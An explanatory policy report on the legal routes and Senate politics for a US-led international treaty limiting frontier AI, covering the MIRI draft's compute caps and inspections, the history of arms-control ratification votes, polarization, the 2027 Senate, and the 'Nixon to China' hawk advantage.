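# How a US-led international AI treaty could win and keep support from both parties

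## What an AI treaty would require and how the United States joins one

An international AI treaty is an agreement between governments to limit or control the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some aim mainly at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that such systems could help people build weapons or escape human control. They also doubt that any country can address the danger alone, since developers elsewhere would continue. No agreement with such limits is in force. Governments have mostly published principles and collected voluntary promises from companies. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that many researchers argue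 these measures are not enough.

The United States could join such an agreement by several legal routes, which differ in who must vote for it. The available routes depend largely on what the agreement would require governments to do.

### What the proposed treaties contain

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development before it reaches superintelligence, until researchers know how to build it safely.

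The central limit applies to training, when a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Governments in the coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

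The proposed ceiling on training compute is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale, so the treaty would roll back what developers can do as well as limit further growth.

Enforcing a cap on training requires knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to monitoring. The threshold is based on how long training would take. At a realistic half of their top speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in roughly a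 week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters, and monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. Companies would keep ownership of their hardware.

The most contentious part of the draft is its restrictions on research. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, along with the design of faster AI chips. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea."

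The parties would verify each other's compliance using spy satellites, whistleblowers, permanent monitoring of declared sites and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. The council that approves challenge inspections would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would then rely on its own intelligence services. In another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fifteen-member council approves inspections by majority vote. No country could block an inspection alone, but other countries could outvote the United States. Both versions allow the parties to move from sanctions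 to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who keeps trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the chance far lower will think the agreement sacrifices a great deal to guard against a small risk.

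Scholefield and colleagues favor a conditional treaty, which would interfere less at the start. Once a training run crossed a computing threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine the models, and development would stop only if they judged the risk unacceptable. There is no agreed threshold, and the proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The treaty would also rely heavily on tests that are still immature, and Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues would stop development early because they do not trust anyone to recognize the danger in time, while a conditional treaty would spare developers a halt that may prove unnecessary.

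A more modest agreement could cover only incident reporting. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report harm caused by AI, partly because people often support precautions only after seeing damage. Governments could agree to share those reports without limiting training runs. Agreements this light are easier to accept, but they reveal little about a government that wants to cheat. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union violated it by running a secret weapons program until defectors exposed the work.

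### American leadership over several decades

A US-led treaty is one that the United States helps to design, joins itself and presses others to join. The United States can lead without having sole control, and under the MIRI draft it would have to, since China would hold an equal veto. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, a lasting pause would need the United States, China and enforcement in other countries.

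The MIRI draft is "long-horizon" in that it has no end date and its halt could last "decades." Governments might lift the halt once researchers had a years-long record of success in keeping AI systems to human purposes and controls on misuse were strong, but nobody knows when those conditions will be met.

Thirty years spans fifteen Congresses, five elections for every Senate seat and, because nobody can win the presidency more than twice, normally at least four presidents. Under the draft, the members of the governing council pay for the inspection body, so Congress would have to approve the American share repeatedly. Each administration would have to send inspectors, admit foreign ones and agree to changes in the limits as technology moved, and each could withdraw on twelve months' notice. A president who negotiates a treaty with only one party's support is therefore relying on the other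 party to run it later.

### Four routes into an agreement

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for agreements that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, distinguishes these treaties from executive agreements, which also bind the country but do not need that vote. Governments can also make political commitments, which have no legal force.

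Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning that courts can apply them directly, as they would a federal statute. Others bind the United States to its treaty partners, but American courts and officials cannot enforce them until Congress passes an implementing law.

| Route | Who votes | Majority needed | Change in domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Senate | Two-thirds of senators present | A separate statute, unless the treaty is self-executing |
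| Congressional-executive agreement | House and Senate | Ordinary majority in each, but usually 60 senators to end debate | The approving law can contain the new rules |
| Sole executive agreement | Nobody | None | None if the president's existing powers suffice; otherwise a statute |
| Political commitment | Nobody | None | None; existing law still governs |

An **Article II treaty** is named for the article of the Constitution that lets the president make treaties with the Senate's advice and consent. The president's negotiators settle and sign a text, and the president sends it to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the Senate's procedure. The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate with a favorable recommendation, an unfavorable one or none, or can take no action. Unlike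 a bill, a treaty does not die when a two-year Congress ends, and it can stay with the committee indefinitely. If the committee has reported it but the full Senate has not finished with it by then, it returns to the committee, which must report it again. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, 40 years after the United Nations adopted it.

On the floor, senators may amend the treaty's text, though they often skip this stage by unanimous consent. They then take up the resolution of ratification, the document in which the Senate gives its advice and consent, and can attach conditions to it. A reservation changes the United States' obligations under the treaty, an understanding sets out how the United States interprets a clause, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions, and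 other countries must agree to any change in the treaty's text.

Conditions need only a simple majority, while the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, 51 can add a condition that drives away a foreign partner, and 34 can defeat the treaty. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the governing council could amend the main text by consensus, so an American president and the Chinese government could rewrite the treaty without another Senate vote. The Senate seems very unlikely to consent to that without a condition protecting its own role. If the resolution passes, the president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty.

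The filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate, applies to treaties too. Ending debate takes a procedure called cloture, which requires 60 votes in a full Senate. If a treaty has 67 supporters, a filibuster can do little more than delay the vote, since cloture leaves at most thirty more hours before it. The filibuster matters far more for ordinary legislation, where it raises the number of votes needed from 51 to 60.

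Presidents rarely submit international agreements to the Senate as treaties. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements have been executive agreements. That figure covers everything from postal arrangements to military bases, so it is weak evidence of how a president would handle a major AI treaty. The Senate approves most of the treaties it receives, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*, but presidents choose which treaties to submit and have reason to hold back any they expect to lose.

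A **congressional-executive agreement** is one that Congress authorizes by passing a law, before or after the negotiations. The practice dates from 1792, when Congress let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign post offices. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way. Opponents in the Senate can filibuster the bill unless Congress has adopted special rules to limit debate, as it has for some trade agreements. This route gives the House a vote, which it does not have on an Article II treaty, and lets Congress approve the agreement and write the rules to carry it out in a single law.

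The president can make a **sole executive agreement** under the office's own constitutional powers, and it binds the country without a vote in Congress. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements to settle financial claims with foreign governments, and the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took the same form. The president's legal authority is strong where the Constitution gives the office exclusive power, as in recognizing a foreign government. Elsewhere, congressional silence may help the president in court, but open opposition from Congress makes the agreement's legality very doubtful.

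**Political commitment.** The president needs no vote for a political commitment either, because it has no legal force, though it can still matter. The 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders, human rights and cooperation, were a political commitment. An arrangement to exchange reports of AI incidents could be one too, if the government shared only reports it already had. Forcing companies to file new reports would require authority from a statute.

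No court has drawn a clear line between agreements that must go to the Senate and those that need not. When opponents of NAFTA sued over its form, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question and declined to rule. In practice the State Department decides by weighing factors such as the risks for the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation, past practice, the expected duration and the wishes of Congress. Nearly all of these would favor going to the Senate for an AI treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers for decades.

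Presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements as treaties, and the Senate has declared, when consenting to several of them, that it would consider any militarily significant limit on American forces or armaments only under Article II. However, federal law allows such limits to be approved by either a treaty or further legislation. Congress used legislation in 1972 to approve the SALT I interim agreement, a five-year limit on American and Soviet missiles. Legal scholars disagree about how far legislation can replace a treaty. John Yoo has argued that the Constitution requires Article II for arms control but not for international commerce, while others regard a congressional-executive agreement as a complete alternative. An AI treaty would fall into both of Yoo's categories, because the same chips have commercial and military uses.

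### A limit on private training runs

Suppose a company in Texas plans a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States has accepted the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ in a binding agreement with China. The agreement obliges the American government to prevent the run, but the company is not a party to it. To stop the company, officials need a rule of American law that forbids the run and a penalty for breaking that rule.

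The treaty alone would probably not supply that rule. Its provisions take effect in American courts only if they are self-executing or Congress has implemented them, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains. In the MIRI draft, each government agrees "to ban and prohibit" large runs, which reads like a promise to make law. The draft is more explicit about forbidden research, where governments commit to passing any laws they need to punish offenders.

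Scher and colleagues expect Congress to pass a law, and they cite two precedents. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Commerce Department issued rules for companies. After ratification of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals concerned. Besides a ban, an AI statute would have to give inspectors access to private buildings and perhaps fund the compensation that the Constitution requires when the government takes private property.

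A president who wanted to avoid Congress could sign a sole executive agreement and look for authority in existing law, which offers some. Export controls already restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with foreigners, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. But ordering a company to cancel a run goes much further than ordering it to report one, and export law barely applies to an American company that trains a model at home for its own use. The Supreme Court has also been wary of presidents who intervene in private business without Congress. In 1952 it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and in 2008, in *Medellín v. Texas*, it held that a president could not turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law by memorandum. A court might still accept a narrow order in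 an emergency, but the next president could revoke it, as President Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025.

The two remaining routes go through Congress. For an Article II treaty, the president would need 67 votes in a full Senate and then a statute, which would require a majority in the House and, if there were a filibuster, 60 senators. With a congressional-executive agreement, one bill could both approve the ceiling and impose it on the company, so the House majority and the 60 senators would be enough. The president would need seven fewer Senate votes but would face a dispute over whether limits on AI count as arms control.

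## What counts as bipartisan support, and how often arms treaties have had it

The Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty needs votes from both. Politicians use "bipartisan" for anything from a handful of votes across party lines to a nearly unanimous Senate.

By the loosest standard, a treaty has bipartisan support if the president's party gets enough votes from the other party to reach two-thirds of the senators voting. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, met this standard even though two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it. Ninety-seven senators voted, so the treaty needed 65 votes. All 58 Democrats voted for it, according to Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010), so it needed only seven Republicans. Thirteen of the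 39 who voted supported it, six more than necessary.

A stricter standard requires a majority of the voting senators in each party, which New START did not have. An even stricter standard is near-unanimity, which can be set at 85 percent of each party. That figure is arbitrary, but any cutoff from 81 to 88 percent would sort the votes since 1963 the same way.

From here on, "bipartisan support" means support from a majority of each party's senators, which is the most useful test for an AI treaty meant to last decades. A later president has less reason to carry out a treaty that most of their own party's senators voted against, even though a treaty that passes with 67 votes binds the country as firmly as one that passes unanimously.

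Support for a treaty's goal is also different from a vote for its text. A senator could want to stop superintelligence and still vote against the MIRI draft because it would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests, shows how long a goal can have support before the Senate approves the text. President Nixon signed it in 1974. The Committee on Foreign Relations recommended it, with a reservation, in February 1987, but it was still on the Senate's calendar in May 1988. The Senate approved it 98 to 0 in 1990, with the original cap unchanged, after the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated new verification rules.

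### The votes since 1963

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018), a study of how presidents win approval for arms control, lists the major arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, some of which other countries also joined. The table below follows that list, corrects several entries and adds the Chemical Weapons Convention. The percentages are shares of the senators who voted.

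| Agreement and subject | Year of vote | President at the time | For–against | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space) | 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty (nuclear weapons in orbit) | 1967 | Johnson (D) | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1969 | Nixon (R) | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
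| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (missile defenses) | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I interim agreement (long-range missiles) | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties (size of underground blasts) | 1990 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
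| CFE Treaty (conventional forces in Europe) | 1991 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1992 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II (further cuts to the same weapons) | 1996 | Clinton (D) | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Clinton (D) | 74–26 | 100% | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests) | 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
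| Moscow Treaty (deployed nuclear warheads) | 2003 | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

The SALT I interim agreement was the one item that went through both chambers as legislation, and the House approved it 329 to 7.

Some of the corrections affect what the record means. Kreps and colleagues date the START I vote to 1994, under President Clinton, but the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* dates it to October 1, 1992, when George H. W. Bush was president. The later date makes it look as if Republicans were helping a Democratic president, when 88 percent of them were supporting their own president's treaty. The CFE vote took place in November 1991, not 1992, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 273*. The Senate voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1969 and on the Moscow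 Treaty in March 2003, each within a few months of the year that Kreps and colleagues give. They also put Democratic support for New START at 90 percent, when it was unanimous.

The table covers fifteen agreements, since one row lists two treaties. The Senate approved fourteen, and thirteen of those had bipartisan support. Ten had nearly unanimous support in both parties. The INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, also had opponents in both parties. The Los Angeles Times (1988) named four Republicans and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina.

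A majority of each party's senators voted for each of the eleven arms agreements that the Senate considered before 1997, but for only two of the four it has voted on since. One of those two, the Chemical Weapons Convention, barely qualified, with votes from 29 of 55 Republicans. New START passed without a Republican majority, and the Washington Times (2010) noted that it had received the fewest yes votes of any approved arms pact of its kind. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in what the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* described as a mostly party-line vote.

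Opposition-party support fell from 98 percent for the INF Treaty in 1988 to 33 percent for New START in 2010, but this partly reflects which party was in opposition, so it is not good evidence of a steady decline. The Democrats, who have generally been keener on arms control, were the opposition in 1988, and the Republicans were in 2010. Democratic support for these treaties has never fallen below 83 percent under a president of either party.

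A fairer comparison uses only votes held under Democratic presidents. The share of Republicans in favor was 76 percent in 1963, 100 in 1967, 91 in 1996, 53 in 1997, 7 in 1999 and 33 in 2010. Support still declines, but there are only six votes, and two of them overstate Republican support for a Democratic president's treaties. The 1996 and 1997 votes were on START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Bush administration had signed in January 1993, in its last weeks. Among the treaties in the table that a Democratic president signed, the last to win most Republican votes was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Senate voted on it after Nixon took office. The unanimous vote for the Moscow Treaty, four years after the test-ban defeat, is also evidence against a steady decline.

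### Treaties that never reached a vote

The Senate approved fourteen of the fifteen treaties in the table. That rate makes approval look easier than it is, because the table leaves out the treaties that presidents gave up on when they expected to lose.

*Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) describes several cases in which domestic politics limited arms control. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, to support a complete ban, and he believed the Senate would not approve one without them. He settled for the 1963 treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs opposed it and would have demanded too much in return for their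 support. (Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of serious talks on the subject.) SALT II was negotiated over seven years under three presidents but never came to a vote in the full Senate.

Counting those three as failures lowers the approval rate from 93 percent to 78 percent, or fourteen out of eighteen. Even that figure is too high, because it omits treaties that officials dropped before they left any record, which nobody can count. The Senate can also shape a treaty before voting on it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty appears in the table as a success with support from both parties, but Kennedy chose it over a stronger treaty partly because of how the Senate was likely to vote.

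Selection raises the winning margins as well as the approval rate. A president with 60 likely votes has good reason to wait, renegotiate or withdraw, so the treaties that reach the floor tend to be those with votes to spare. The record therefore shows only that senators of both parties have often voted together for arms limits that the president and the military had already accepted. It is weak evidence of how they would treat a more demanding proposal, such as a halt to frontier AI development, which would require more of private industry than any agreement in the table.

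### Ideological distance and the wish to deny a victory

Political scientists have studied whether the growing distance between the parties caused the decline. American University's *How Does Polarization Impact US Foreign Policy?* (2024), an interview with the political scientist Jordan Tama, reports that Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote together on foreign policy less often than they used to. According to a review from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), many studies, "but not all", find that polarization at home carries over into foreign policy.

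Kenneth Schultz, who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, argued in a 2017 article summarized by the Niskanen Center that polarization makes risky undertakings such as treaties and military action harder, because presidents cannot count on votes from both parties. He argued that it also makes American promises less believable, since policy may change when the other party takes office. A former diplomat writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2020 drew on the same work and said that Senate approval of treaties, once regular, had become ever more tenuous.

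"Polarization" covers two motives for opposing a treaty. Senators may have moved so far from the president that they sincerely dislike treaties the president would sign, or they may find a treaty tolerable but want to deny the president a victory. If sincere dislike is the main motive, negotiators can win votes by changing the text, with tougher inspections or looser limits. If the main motive is to deny the president a victory, a better text will help less, and who gets the credit may matter more.

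Kreps and colleagues built a mathematical model that contains both motives, and it explains why they are so hard to separate. Let *m* be the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military and *f* the share that its rival spends. A senator values the outcome at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*).

The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing for, such as influence abroad, and *g* measures how much the senator cares about it. Hawks have a high *g*. A senator from the other party may also receive a partisan benefit, π, if the treaty fails.

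Suppose both countries spend 40 percent of their resources on the military, and a treaty would bring the United States down to 20 percent and its rival to 30. American civilian resources would grow by 0.2, while the American share of the prize would fall from one-half to two-fifths, a loss of 0.1 × *g*. A senator with *g* = 1 and no partisan motive gains 0.1 overall and votes for the treaty. If the same senator would also gain 0.15 from the president's defeat, the balance falls to −0.05 and the senator votes no. A hawk with *g* = 2.5 and no partisan motive also votes no, because 0.2 − 0.25 is −0.05. Both senators would need the same concession to change their votes.

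Roll calls alone therefore cannot show which motive is driving senators, but comparing votes offers some clues. Seven percent of Republican senators voted for Clinton's test ban in 1999, while every Republican who voted on George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty in 2003 supported it. Republican senators' ideology did not change that much in under four years. The change of president probably mattered, but so did the texts, since the test ban would have been permanent and the Moscow Treaty required cuts that Bush already wanted. In 1996, 91 percent of Republican senators voted to let Clinton complete START II. A party determined to deny him every success would not have done that, although a Republican president had negotiated the treaty.

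Republicans gained six Senate seats in November 2010, weeks before the New START vote, and a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up." The treaty had not changed, and most of the newly elected senators would not take their seats until January, but the prospect of delay gave opponents more bargaining power. Their hard bargaining does not prove spite, because a sincere hawk would use the same leverage to get more.

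On this evidence, growing distance between the parties better explains the long decline in Republican support, while the president's party seems to explain much of the sharp movement from one vote to the next. The president's party probably matters partly because senators want to deny the other party's president a victory, and partly because they may trust a president of their own party who says a deal is safe, but nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

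Another reason for caution in applying this research to AI is how it measures senators' hawkishness. No direct measure exists, so Kreps and colleagues use a general left-right score calculated from votes on all subjects. That score may be a poor guide to a senator's vote on AI if the issue divides each party internally.

Kreps and colleagues expect either kind of polarization to make presidents, especially Democrats, avoid the Senate. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Peake, they predict that presidents will design deals as executive agreements to avoid needing ratification. If so, the voting record understates the effects of polarization, because the treaties most likely to lose never come to a vote.

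### The Senate that convenes in January 2027

The Senate elected in 2024 had 53 Republicans and 47 members who caucused with the Democrats (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). The Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 midterms. Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska, the last race to be called, brought their caucus to 56 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Two of the 56 don't belong to the party. The Republicans will have 44 seats.

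If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. If all 56 members of the Democratic caucus support it, it also needs 11 of the 44 Republicans, or 25 percent. In the outgoing Senate, it would have needed 20 Republicans, or 38 percent. The pivotal senator, whose vote decides whether the treaty reaches two-thirds, is now the eleventh most willing Republican instead of the twentieth.

The difference is large enough to change the result. If the Democrats were united and one in three Republicans supported an AI treaty, as with New START, about 18 of the outgoing 53 Republicans would vote for it and it would fail with 65 votes. In the new Senate, the same rate would produce 14 or 15 Republican votes and a total of 70 or 71. At the rate of the 1999 test-ban vote, the treaty would get three Republican votes in the new Senate and fail with 59. Bipartisan support, if it means a majority of each party,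 would require 23 Republican votes there, for a total of 79.

Absences reduce the number of votes a treaty needs. If three Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 65 votes instead of 67, and nine Republicans would be enough. An opponent who won't vote yes can therefore help a little by not voting.

It is optimistic to assume that every Democrat would vote yes. The new seats include Texas, Kansas, South Carolina, Mississippi and Alaska, where Democrats rarely win, and Peltola ran as an independent-minded moderate. For each Democrat who votes no, one more Republican must vote yes. The remaining Republicans may also be harder to persuade than their predecessors. Nearly all of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START have left the Senate, and in 2026 the party lost its seat in Maine, the only state that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had a Republican senator.

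An AI agreement approved by ordinary legislation would need only four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, along with a majority in the House, where the Democrats also won control. With either route, the president has to want the agreement, and President Trump's term runs until January 2029. If Trump negotiated a treaty and all 44 Republican senators supported it, it would still need the votes of 23 of the 56 Democrats, who would be the opposition and had just campaigned against him.

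## Why hawkish presidents find it easier to win approval for agreements

In February 1972 President Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism, flew to Beijing and met Mao Zedong, whose government the United States did not recognize. Many observers concluded that only a president with Nixon's record could have made the trip without being called soft on communism. "Nixon to China" became shorthand for the belief that hawks can win support for cooperation with a rival more easily than doves can.

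If hawkish presidents do find it easier to win approval for agreements, an AI treaty that President Trump signed would start with an advantage over the same treaty from a Democrat. The Senate's arms-control votes since 1963 fit this view, with an average of 96 percent of voting senators in favor under Republican presidents and 79 percent under Democratic ones. But there were only fourteen votes, and a simpler explanation for the gap is that Republican senators, who were the most likely to object, were usually voting on their own party's treaty when a Republican was president. The case for a hawk's advantage therefore depends more on reasoning and on experiments with voters than on the voting record.

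### Why a hawk's signature tells senators more

*To Agree or Not to Agree*, a 2025 article by Goldfien in *International Security*, sets out the standard argument, which starts from a gap in knowledge. Presidents have intelligence reports and expert advisers, so they know more than voters about whether a rival will keep its word. Voters see only that the president wants a deal and have to guess why.

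A dovish president likes cooperation for its own sake and might sign a treaty even if the rival could not be trusted, so voters can't tell whether the treaty reflects good conditions or the president's leanings. Because a hawk dislikes cooperating with rivals and would do so only if conditions were unusually good, voters can infer that a treaty signed by a hawk is probably safe. Similarly, a surgeon who advises against an operation is more convincing than a friend who has always been afraid of hospitals. This reasoning comes from the political scientist Randall Calvert's work on biased advice.

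In the formula from Kreps and colleagues, hawks have a higher *g*. The treaty in the earlier example cuts American military spending from 40 percent of resources to 20 and the rival's from 40 to 30. Under the formula, it is worth 0.2 − 0.1 × *g* if the rival complies, but only about 0.2 − 0.167 × *g* if the rival cheats and stays at 40.

| President | *g* | Gain if the rival complies | Gain if the rival cheats | When the president signs |
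|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Always |
| Moderate hawk | 1.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Only if the rival will comply |
| Extreme hawk | 2.5 | −0.05 | −0.22 | Never |

A senator who is also a moderate hawk, and who thinks the rival has a 40 percent chance of complying, would vote no because the treaty has an expected value of −0.01 to them. A dove's signature wouldn't change that estimate, because a dove would sign whatever the rival intended. But if a moderate hawk who really does know the rival's intentions signs the same text, the senator can be confident that the rival will comply and votes yes. An extreme hawk's signature would be just as persuasive, but an extreme hawk never signs.

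Kenneth Schultz added elections to the argument in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). In his model, a leader decides whether to make a cooperative gesture to a rival with unknown intentions. The rival can return the gesture or exploit it, and voters then decide whether to keep the leader. If the rival exploits the gesture, voters learn that the rival is dangerous and would rather have a hawk in charge. A dove who took the risk is likely to lose office, while a hawk who took it is still the kind of leader voters want, so hawks have less to lose by trying. Drawing on Schultz, Goldfien adds that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party toward the political center, where it may win votes, while a dove who pursues diplomacy only confirms what voters already suspected.

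### What the survey experiments found

History alone can't show whether hawks have this advantage, because hawkish presidents differ from dovish ones in many other ways, including their party and the rivals they faced. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks therefore ran survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). They described a hypothetical president to American respondents as either a hawk or a dove, chosen at random, and asked what respondents thought of the president's policy toward a rival. Random assignment meant that any consistent difference in approval had to come from the description.

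Respondents were more supportive when a hawk sought better relations than when a dove did. Mattes and Weeks found evidence for two reasons. Respondents had more confidence in the policy if it came from a hawk, which fits the argument about information, and they tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate, which fits Schultz's argument. Hawks had this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

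Goldfien cites several other studies in which cooperative policies won more public support when hawkish leaders carried them out. Another study Goldfien cites found that dovish leaders tended to approach rival countries when they were well ahead in the polls. If that is right, doves seem to expect cooperation to lose them support, and wait until they have support to spare.

These experiments are good evidence about voters' first reactions but weaker evidence about a treaty fight, in which opponents spend months attacking the text and the president. The respondents also weren't senators, who can read classified reports and question officials themselves. This matters because a hawkish president's advantage depends on knowing more than the audience. Goldfien argues that in dictatorships, a hawk has no special power to persuade well-informed members of the ruling elite. By the same logic, a hawk's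 signature should persuade a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee less than it persuades a senator who has no access to the evidence, or whose voters have none.

### How a hawk can lose the advantage

A president who keeps signing agreements stops looking like a hawk. Suppose senators see a 90 percent chance that the president is a moderate hawk and a 10 percent chance that the president is secretly a dove. Suppose each possible deal has a 40 percent chance of being safe, and that a hawk signs only safe deals while a dove signs them all.

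After the president signs a first deal, senators should put the chance that it is safe at 87 percent. But their confidence that the president is a hawk should fall to 78 percent, because a secret dove signs more often than a hawk does. A second signature therefore persuades them less, and they put the chance that the second deal is safe at 75 percent. That chance falls to 62 percent for the third deal, 51 percent for the fourth and 45 percent for the fifth. The moderately hawkish senator, who needs at least an even chance that the rival will comply, votes no on the fifth. These figures are for a case in which nobody learns how the earlier deals turned out. If the rival visibly kept them, the president could recover some credibility.

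Hawkish presidents also have critics further to their right who will oppose an agreement no matter which president signs it. In the 1976 Republican primaries, Ronald Reagan attacked President Ford for pursuing détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union that Ford had inherited from Nixon. Ford won the nomination, but Reagan had shown that cooperating with Moscow could hurt a Republican president politically.

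The advantage also matters only if the hawk wants an agreement. Doves are more likely to seek one, and Goldfien cites research suggesting that foreign governments and publics find them more attractive partners because their interest in cooperation is sincere. A country led by hawks might therefore sign fewer treaties but approve a larger share of them.

### Reagan and the INF Treaty

Reagan came to office with the strongest anticommunist record of any president of the period. At his first press conference in 1981, he called détente a "one-way street." Later that year he offered to cancel the planned deployment of new US missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped their intermediate-range missiles. Many arms-control experts thought the offer was so one-sided that the administration must have wanted the Soviets to refuse it, which they did for several years.

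Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, eventually accepted. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviets had to destroy more than twice as many as the Americans.

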